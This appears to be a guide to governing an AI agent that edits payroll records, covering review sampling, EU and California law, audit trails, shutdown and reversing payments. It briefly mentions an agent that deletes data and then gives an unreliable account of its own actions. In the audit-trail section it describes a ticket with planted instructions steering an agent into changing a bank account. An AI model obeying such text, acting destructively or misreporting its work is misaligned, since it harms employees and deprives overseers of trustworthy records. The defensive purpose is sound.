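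Anthropic's coding agent asks by default before it edits a file or runs most commands. The company warns that these constant requests can cause approval fatigue, in which users pay little attention to what they approve, making the work less safe. To reduce the number of requests, Anthropic introduced a sandbox that lets the agent act freely within set boundaries and requires it to ask only before crossing them. In the company's own use, this cut permission prompts by 84%.

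Of every hundred prompts, 16 remained. Anthropic calls the reduction safe, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions users approved before or after, or whether they read the remaining 16 more carefully. It is also an internal figure about programmers, from October 2025. Still, it shows that most prompts in one real setting were about actions that a boundary could handle. In payroll, a sandbox alone can't set that boundary, so it has to come from fixed rules on the changes themselves.

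An employer can test its reviewers by putting known errors among the changes they review and counting how many they catch. The planted errors use rows that the program writing to the system will always reject, even if a reviewer approves them. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Staff should know that these tests happen. If the catch rate is low, the employer should improve the review screen or shorten the queue before blaming the reviewer.

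### Four hundred changes and one reviewer

Suppose the agent proposes 400 changes a month and 1% of them, or four, are wrong. A reviewer who spends a minute on each change needs six hours and 40 minutes a month to read them all. If the reviewer catches three of the four errors, one still gets through each month.

Now suppose the reviewer gets only 40 changes, chosen with the four questions, and fixed rules check the other 360. The result depends on what those 40 contain and how well the reviewer reads them. Assume that:

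- three of the four errors are among the 40, and each would cost $2,000
- the fourth is among the other 360, would cost $50, and gets past the rules
- with ten minutes for each change, the reviewer catches nine errors in ten

| What the reviewer reads | Errors left per month | Cost of those errors | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, catching 75% | 1.0 | About $1,510 | 6 h 40 min |
| 40 chosen changes, catching 90% | 1.3 | $650 | 6 h 40 min |
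| 40 chosen changes, catching 75% | 1.75 | $1,550 | 40 min, at a minute each |
| 40 changes picked at random, catching 90% | 3.64 | About $5,510 | 6 h 40 min |

Choosing 40 changes leaves slightly more errors than reading everything, but those errors cost less than half as much. To leave only one error, as reading everything does, the 40 would have to contain 3.3 of the four. Even if the reviewer becomes no more careful and stays at 75%, as in the third row, the employer gets nearly the same protection in dollars for a tenth of the work.

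These figures are invented, and the first assumption matters most. Large changes aren't necessarily the most likely to be wrong, so an employer should look at which changes it had to correct last year and adjust its thresholds. The agent shouldn't choose the 40 itself, because it would treat a change as safe if it hadn't noticed the error in it.

No method of choosing which changes to review can catch a change the agent failed to make. If the program reads only the first page of names, the 30 people it misses won't appear on the reviewer's list. They can be found only by comparing the agent's changes with the approved names.

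### Whether people can keep up with agents

Some in the industry think human approval won't last. Paul Fipps, ServiceNow's president of global customer operations, said at a Fortune conference that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep their agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). He also said that Standard Chartered's chief operating officer had told him that 77% of employee requests at the bank no longer need a member of staff.

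He has a point about speed and volume. A program can change 80 salaries before anyone has read the first, and nobody could follow every step of an agent that handles thousands of requests. But ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it gains if customers conclude that people can't control them.

But most of those requests don't need approval. In TechTarget's *ServiceNow AI push exposes different priorities in HR and IT* (2026), Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, lists checking vacation balances and approving timesheets among the low-risk HR tasks ready for automation. Looking up a balance doesn't change any records. In the same article, Lisa Highfield of the advisory firm McLean & Co. warns that shared platforms make IT and HR look more alike than they are. She says a wrong answer from an IT agent leads to another ticket, while a critical HR error may mean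 "a compliance issue or a damaged employee relationship".

At the invented employer, the 40 changes that matter take less than seven hours a month to review. An employer with 100,000 staff and the same proportions would have about 3,300 such changes a month. Reviewing them would take 555 hours, or three or four full-time reviewers. That is a real expense, but a company of that size already employs people to check its payroll.

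Payroll also leaves time for approval. Most changes take effect at the next pay run, so a raise can wait a day without anyone being paid late. An agent defending a network against an attack can't wait like that, so Fipps's argument is much stronger there. In payroll, fixed rules can keep up with the agent's speed while people review the changes that have serious consequences. Approval fails when an employer sends people every change, or gives them so little time that they click without checking.

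### When the law requires a person

The invented employer has all its staff in the United States, so the two European laws below would matter only if it hired in Europe. The third law applies if it employs people in California.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, summarises it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. When an employer relies on either of these exceptions, the employee can still ask for a person to step in and contest the decision. If a reviewer approves a decision without reading it, Article 22 probably still applies, because the software made the decision.

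The European Commission has proposed loosening the rules on automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. Employers should check the current text before relying on either version.

The EU AI Act classes some employment software as high-risk, including systems meant to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to "make decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships", as quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*. A system that decides who gets a raise probably qualifies. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and a human in the loop, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

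Requiring a person's approval doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the European Commission's draft guidelines, the law requires human involvement in high-risk systems, but that involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a person makes. Not every HR tool is high-risk, according to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, and the guidelines aren't binding.

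The amended act covers a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A lawyer would need to judge whether a new model or an added tool counts as a significant change to a payroll agent.

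California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies from 1 July 2027. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from using an automated decision system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. These bans apply to any use of such a system, including in payroll. The duty to involve a person is narrower and covers only discipline and dismissal:

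- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system for such a decision.
- If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.
- If that person can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
- An employer that relied primarily on the system must tell the employee so in a separate written notice.

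The penalty is $500 per violation. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system, so it needs good records of its approvals. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies".

The reviewer of a dismissal has to see the evidence for it as well as the change set. The change set would show that an employee's status changes to "terminated" on 14 November, but not why.

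The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered virtually all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The version that passed has no specific provision on raises. It also doesn't define discipline, so a punitive pay cut could count. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions still apply, and employers have to check those too.

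Most ordinary payroll changes probably don't need human review under any of the three laws, because they carry out a decision that a person has already made. A similar-looking change can need review if the software makes the decision.

| Probably outside | Possibly covered |
|---|---|
| Entering a raise that managers have approved for named people | Choosing who gets a raise from performance scores (EU) |
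| Adding hours from a signed timesheet | Cutting someone's pay because software rated their work as poor (EU, and California if it is discipline) |
| Replacing a bank account at the employee's request | Stopping someone's wages because software suspects fraud (EU, and California if it is discipline) |
| Issuing final pay after a manager has dismissed someone | Choosing whom to dismiss (EU and California) |

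If the approval for a 3% raise names the 80 people who will get it, the agent is only carrying out the employer's decision. If the agent has to work out from an unclear memo whether staff on probation qualify, it is helping to decide who gets paid more. The employer should have a person settle that question before the agent draws up the list.

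## Record, detect and reverse changes

An approver can miss a wrong raise, and some errors go unnoticed until an employee reads a payslip. The employer then has to find out what the agent did, stop it if necessary and correct people's pay. To do this, it needs an audit trail that is protected from alteration and records who changed what, when and on whose authority.

### What the audit trail must hold

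| Item | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| The requester and their exact words | Who asked, and for what |
| The agent, model version, prompt and tool list | Which configuration was running, since any of these may have changed since |
| The text the agent read | Whether a ticket or memo steered it |
| The code it ran | How it chose people and calculated pay |
| Each API call, with old and new values | What changed, and what to restore |
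| The approval | Who accepted which list |
| The result, read back from the HR system | Whether the change took effect |

The code has to be in the record itself, because the same request may produce a different program the next time. For the 3% raise, with one employee promoted before the changes went through, the entry might look like this:

```
request      REQ-1028-417, maria@example.com, 28 Oct 2026, 10:02
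             "apply the approved 3% raise to the 80 people
             in Support from 1 November"
agent        raise-agent@example.com, acting for Maria
             exact model version, prompt v14, tool list v6
text read    approval memo SUP-2026-11 (copy stored)
             find_workers result, 80 rows (reference stored)
code run     raise.py (copy stored), hash 9b07...
API calls    10:03:11  find_workers("Support")     80 rows
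             10:03:14  propose_raise(SUP-2026-11)  80 rows accepted
approval     dana@example.com, 15:40, change set hash 71af...
writes       employee 1042   5000.00 -> 5150.00   from 2026-11-01
             (78 more rows)
             employee 1117   not written: pay is now 5600.00
result       79 written, 1 returned for a new decision
read back    15:45, all 79 match
```

The broker and the HR system should write these lines, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete them. To make tampering visible, the logging software can store a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous hash:

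```
hash(n) = H(entry(n) + hash(n-1))
```

If someone alters an old log entry, every later hash stops matching. But anyone who controls the logging software could recalculate all the hashes, so the employer should also copy the latest hash to a separate system each day.

### Why a shared account hides the requester

Suppose Tom's raise went through the HR assistant's shared service account. The HR system's log would show that this account changed his pay from $5,000 to $5,400 at 14:06. The entry would look the same whether Maria had asked for the change, a scheduled job had made it, or the agent had followed a sentence in a ticket. An investigator could search the chat log for requests just before 14:06, but several people may have been using the assistant then. The employer can avoid this guesswork by giving each request an identifier and attaching that identifier to every call made to carry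 it out.

When an agent uses delegated access, the log identifies the person it acted for, but that person may not have requested the change. If Maria's agent reads a ticket containing planted instructions and changes a bank account, the log correctly shows the agent acting for Maria, even though she never asked for the change. An investigator can tell that she didn't request it only by reading what she typed and what the agent read.

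The agent's calls and the values in the database are the evidence of what changed. The agent's own explanation can't replace them, since it is as unreliable here as it was after the Replit deletion. It may still give an investigator a lead, such as which memo the agent relied on, so the log can include it if it is labelled as the agent's statement.

### What Workday records, and for how long

Workday's View AI Agent User Audit Trail report shows whether an agent acted alone or for a person. When an agent acts for a person, the report lists the agent under "By User" and the person under "On Behalf Of User". When it acts alone, its own account appears under "By User". According to Workday's *Setup Considerations* for agent security, using separate accounts for the two modes also keeps auditors from confusing one mode with the other.

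Workday's general audit trail records the old value, the new value, who submitted the change and when. Auditors can view this history but can't change it, according to Workday.

Workday provides reports of an agent's inputs and outputs only for agents it built itself, and the data behind those reports goes back 30 days. A separate user activity log shows which tasks and reports an account opened, from which network address, and whether it read, changed or downloaded data. Workday keeps this log for about 30 days, recommends exporting it at least weekly, and warns that it isn't an auditing function.

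Keeping input and output data for 30 days is not long enough for payroll. If the agent enters the raise on 28 October and payday is 30 November, 33 days pass before anyone sees a wrong payslip. By then, the data from the day of the change are gone. An employer should therefore export both the input and output data every week, starting before the agent makes its first change. Exports can still be incomplete, because the activity report returns at most 50,000 results when run on screen, or 250,000 when run in the background.

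Workday logs a change to a salary but not the ticket that led to it, so anyone who runs an agent that Workday didn't build has to record the request, the model version, the prompt, the text the agent read, the code and the output themselves. The same division applies to other systems, such as SAP's SuccessFactors HR software, which can log which record was changed through its API, how, when and by whom. The audit reports SAP generates are available for only 48 hours, but the report files are separate from the underlying logs.

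### Full logs and private pay data

A complete log copies the sensitive data that the agent handles. The raise adds 80 salaries to the log, and a day of sorting tickets might add bank account numbers and medical reasons for leave. The engineers who maintain the agent may then be able to read pay data that they can't see in the HR system. Workday restricts audit data to an Auditor group and tells customers to check their privacy procedures before they decide how to use activity logging.

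One remedy is to keep times, identifiers, hashes and error messages in the engineers' log, and the text and values in a separate, encrypted store. Investigators would need to record a reason before opening the encrypted store.

Replacing a salary with its hash doesn't hide it. A monthly salary between $3,000 and $10,000 has only 700,000 possible values in cents, so a computer can hash them all and find the match almost at once. A keyed hash, which also uses a secret, prevents this as long as the secret stays safe.

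A hash also can't recover text that somebody has since edited or deleted, so the employer should keep full copies of tickets, CVs and other material that outsiders or employees can write. A reference is usually enough for HR records whose history the system already keeps.

### What the law asks of payroll records

Federal wage rules require employers to keep payroll records for at least three years, and federal tax rules require them to keep employment tax records for at least four. These rules don't require employers to keep every prompt that long, but if the agent's log is the only evidence of who authorised a raise, the employer should keep that part of the log with the payroll records.

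Federal securities law also requires companies listed in the United States to keep books and records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion.

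An auditor might pick 25 pay changes and ask who authorised each one, whether that person was allowed to, and whether the amount in the system matches the approval. Changes made by an agent have to pass the same test. The auditor may also ask who can alter the agent's prompt, tools and permissions, because those people may be able to get around the approval.

The assessment covers the errors a faulty control could allow as well as those it did allow. An overpayment of $12,360 is too small to distort a large company's accounts, but a missing approval check that allowed 80 wrong raises this month might allow a much larger error next month.

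### Catching errors before payday

Payroll staff usually compare the draft pay run with the previous one. Workday says it has a dashboard that shows gross and net totals for the current period and the five before it. Most of the errors described earlier would barely change the company total, but they are much easier to see in department totals.

| Error | Support's November pay (expected $412,000) | All other departments (expected $5,600,000) | People whose salary changed (expected 80) |
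|---|---|---|---|
| Missing department filter | $412,000 | $5,768,000 | 1,200 |
| Raise sent twice | $424,360 | $5,600,000 | 80, with 160 changes |
| Only the first page of names | $407,500 | $5,600,000 | 50 |
| Effective date of 1 October | $424,000, including back pay for October | $5,600,000 | 80 |
| Monthly figure in an annual field | $34,333 | $5,600,000 | 80 |

Every row differs from the expected totals in at least one department, but checking only the number of people would miss three of the errors. The expected figures must come from the approval, not the agent. Payroll staff should also compare the same 80 people in both months, because an ordinary transfer into Support also changes the department's total.

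Workday says its audit trail report can list everything a particular account changed over a period. Someone other than the agent should run the report, count the changes and compare the list with the approved names.

Percentage alerts are less useful here. Workday's example rule for auditing pay differences uses the same 10% threshold as Paychex's, so it would also miss the doubled raise. An employer that copies the rule should also test that it reports large falls in pay, such as a salary dropping to $429.

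The sample rule also uses what Workday calls worker eligibility rules to cover workers in one region and exclude executives. According to Workday's *Reference* on payroll audit reports, Workday doesn't display the alert flag for such rules on the payroll result, the worker's profile or the reports that compare pay periods. Someone who reads only the comparison could conclude that the audit had found nothing. The exceptions are in the separate Payroll Audit Exceptions report.

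None of these totals change when wages go to the wrong bank account, so bank details need their own alert. Microsoft found the payroll thieves' changes in Workday's logs under the events "Change My Account" and "Manage Payment Elections". It recommends checking these events together with new mailbox rules. Security Risk Advisors' *Payroll Pirates* (2026) treats a mailbox rule that hides messages about direct deposit as a strong sign that someone is preparing fraud.

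An agent that changes a bank account leaves no such trace in a mailbox. The employer can tell the employee about the change through a second channel, such as a text to a phone number that was on file beforehand. It can also hold payments when several employees have the same new account. Some of them will be couples who share an account, which the employer can confirm by phone.

### Stopping the agent

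To stop an agent, an administrator has to take away its access:

1. Switch off the broker's connection to the HR system, which blocks every call that goes through it.
2. Disable the agent's OAuth client and revoke its access and refresh tokens.
3. Stop the running program, but keep a copy of the sandbox and its files for the investigation.
4. Try a harmless call with the old token and check that it fails.
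5. List everything the agent has already submitted, and put it on hold.

Waiting for an agent's tokens to expire takes too long, since one part of Workday's guide lists a 24-hour lifetime for refresh tokens. Workday describes deactivating an agent as hiding it from users, so an administrator should also disable the agent's client.

Resetting passwords and revoking tokens may not be enough after a break-in. Security Risk Advisors warns that an attacker may have persuaded a user to give an application lasting access, which can survive both steps. Administrators therefore also need to check which applications users have authorised and remove any they don't recognise.

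The fifth step matters most in payroll, because revoking a token doesn't withdraw changes the agent has already made. Some may be waiting in an approver's inbox or the broker's queue. Others may be in the HR system with a future date, such as a raise entered on 28 October that takes effect on 1 November. A separate payroll product may already have copied these changes. If the pay run is complete, the payment file may be on its way to the bank, so someone should call payroll before looking into the cause.

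Vendors are starting to automate the shutdown of agents. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which ServiceNow's software detected a prompt injection and showed which systems it could affect. The software then disabled the agent and its tools and created an incident record, steps that could run with or without a person's approval. ServiceNow ran the demonstration itself, and disabling an agent's tools doesn't reverse changes already in the system, such as a raise.

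### Undoing a change before the cut-off

Before the cut-off, no money has moved, so the employer only has to fix the record. According to Workday, authorised users of its software can cancel a pay change while its approval process is running, rescind it once the process is complete, or correct it.

Correcting one entry doesn't change earlier or later ones. Suppose the agent raised someone's pay twice on 1 November, and a manager then entered a 5% promotion raise from 15 November, calculated from the wrong salary. Correcting the 1 November entry wouldn't fix the 15 November one. Adding a new entry of $5,150 dated 1 December would also leave the November salary wrong.

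A small program can restore all 80 people's old salaries from the change set. It again uses conditional writes, so it changes a salary only if the record still holds the value the agent wrote.

A person should approve the list of restored salaries as they would any other bulk change, and the agent that caused the error shouldn't carry out the restoration. The employer also has to check whether its system requires that approval. At one large Workday customer, corrections, cancellations and rescissions don't go to anyone else for review, according to Texas A&M University System's *Correct, Cancel, and Rescind*. In a setup like that, an agent allowed to correct entries could change a raise after it was approved without a second person seeing the change. The access inventory should list the permission to correct entries alongside the permission for raises.

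### Undoing it after calculation

Once the software has calculated the pay run, a wrong salary also affects gross pay, taxes and deductions. Workday's *Cancel Pay Calculation* recommends correcting the data and recalculating in most cases. Cancelling the calculation is for occasional problems such as a wrong payment date.

If payroll staff have completed a regular pay run but not settled the payments, they must cancel the results for the whole pay group, according to Workday's *Setup Considerations* for payroll reversals. So 80 wrong salaries may delay pay for everyone in the group. Workday also requires staff to cancel completed back-pay calculations in reverse order, including any pay run completed in between. An error found after two more calculations therefore takes much longer to remove than one found at once.

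### Undoing it after payment

After settlement, Workday lets payroll staff reverse a payment as long as they haven't matched it with the bank statement. They can reverse only one result at a time, so 80 wrong payments take 80 reversals. A web service can load offsetting payments in bulk, but it needs the same care as the agent's original program.

A reversal in Workday is an accounting entry that records a negative version of the payment. Workday doesn't settle this entry, so no money comes back. The employer has to recover the money through the bank or from the employee.

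Most US employers pay wages through the ACH network, whose rules are written by Nacha, an association of financial institutions. Nacha allows an employer to reverse a payment only for specific reasons. They include a duplicate, a wrong amount and a wrong account, according to Nacha's *Reversals* (2021). The employer would proceed as follows:

1. It checks that the error is one of the permitted reasons.
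2. It sends the reversal through its own bank in time to reach the employee's bank within five banking days of settlement. For wages that settle on Monday 30 November, the last day is Monday 7 December.
3. It makes a reasonable attempt to notify the employee by the day the reversal settles.
4. It waits to see whether the employee's bank returns the reversal unpaid. If so, it can try again within the same five days, according to The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021).

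The employee's bank doesn't have to process a payroll reversal, and may return it if the account holds too little money, according to Nacha's *Originator Essentials* (2024). If the employee disputes an improper reversal, the bank has about 60 days to return it under the rules in Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*.

The reversal must also be for the same amount as the original payment. In the doubled raise, each person received $154.50 too much before tax, but the employer can't take back only the excess. To recover $12,360, it would have to withdraw 80 complete salaries, worth $424,360 before tax, and pay them again correctly. Some of those employees would have rent due in the meantime. Reversal makes sense for a pay file that was sent twice, but it is a poor remedy for a small overpayment.

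If a thief has redirected the wages, the employer's bank can ask the receiving bank to send the money back. Since October 2024, it has been able to do this for any reason, including suspected fraud (Hall, 2024, *Understanding New ACH Network Anti-Fraud Rules*). The receiving bank must answer within ten banking days, but it can refuse. The thief will probably have emptied the account by then, so the employer should call its bank the same day it discovers the theft. The employer still owes the employee their wages.

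### Recovering overpaid wages

For a small overpayment, it is usually better to correct the salary from 1 November and let the payroll software deduct the difference from the next pay. Each person in Support would then receive $4,995.50 before tax in December instead of $5,150. The 80 people who received about $429 each need an extra payment at once, because underpaid employees shouldn't have to wait until the next pay.

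The law limits deductions from wages. Federal law treats an overpayment much like a wage advance, so an employer can deduct it even if this takes that month's pay below the minimum wage, according to the Texas Workforce Commission's *Deduction Problems under the Texas Payday Law*. The employer must be able to document that the employee received the money early. Texas also requires the employee's written authorisation. Other states have their own rules, which payroll staff should check before the software deducts anything automatically.

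### Correcting the tax filings

Errors in pay also cause errors in tax. Employees and employers each pay 7.65% for Social Security and Medicare combined, at the rates in the IRS's *Publication 15 (2026)* (2025). On the $12,360 overpaid in the doubled raise, that is about $946 from the employees and $946 from the employer, in addition to the income tax withheld from the employees.

If the employer recovers the overpayment in December, it can correct these amounts before it files its return for the last quarter and issues W-2s, the annual statements of wages and tax. If it finds the error in February, it has to correct the quarterly return with Form 941-X and issue corrected W-2s. When employees repay a previous year's wages, the employer can reclaim the Social Security and Medicare taxes but not the income tax it withheld, which employees have to deal with on their own returns. This is a good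 reason to check the pay runs thoroughly before the end of December.

Workday warns that reversals can make tax filing data differ from W-2s, and its tax filing integrations leave out reversed results. Someone therefore has to compare the year's totals with what the employer has filed.

### Why restoring a backup doesn't undo a payment

Suppose that on 1 December the employer restores its payroll database to its state on 27 October. The salaries in the database are correct again, but the money is still in the employees' accounts. The database no longer shows the November run, so the software may calculate it again and pay 1,200 people twice. The year's totals for wages and tax are also wrong, and every new hire, leaver and bank account entered since 27 October is missing.

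The restore can also remove the safeguards against a repeat. If the broker keeps its list of used approvals in the same database, approval SUP-2026-11 will appear unused, and the agent can apply the raise again. The restore can also delete idempotency keys and the audit entries that show what went wrong, if they are stored there.

The broker's records and the audit trail therefore belong in a separate system with its own backups. The employer can restore the October backup to a test copy and look up the old values there. It should then correct the live records one by one, so that the error, the payment and the correction all remain in the history.
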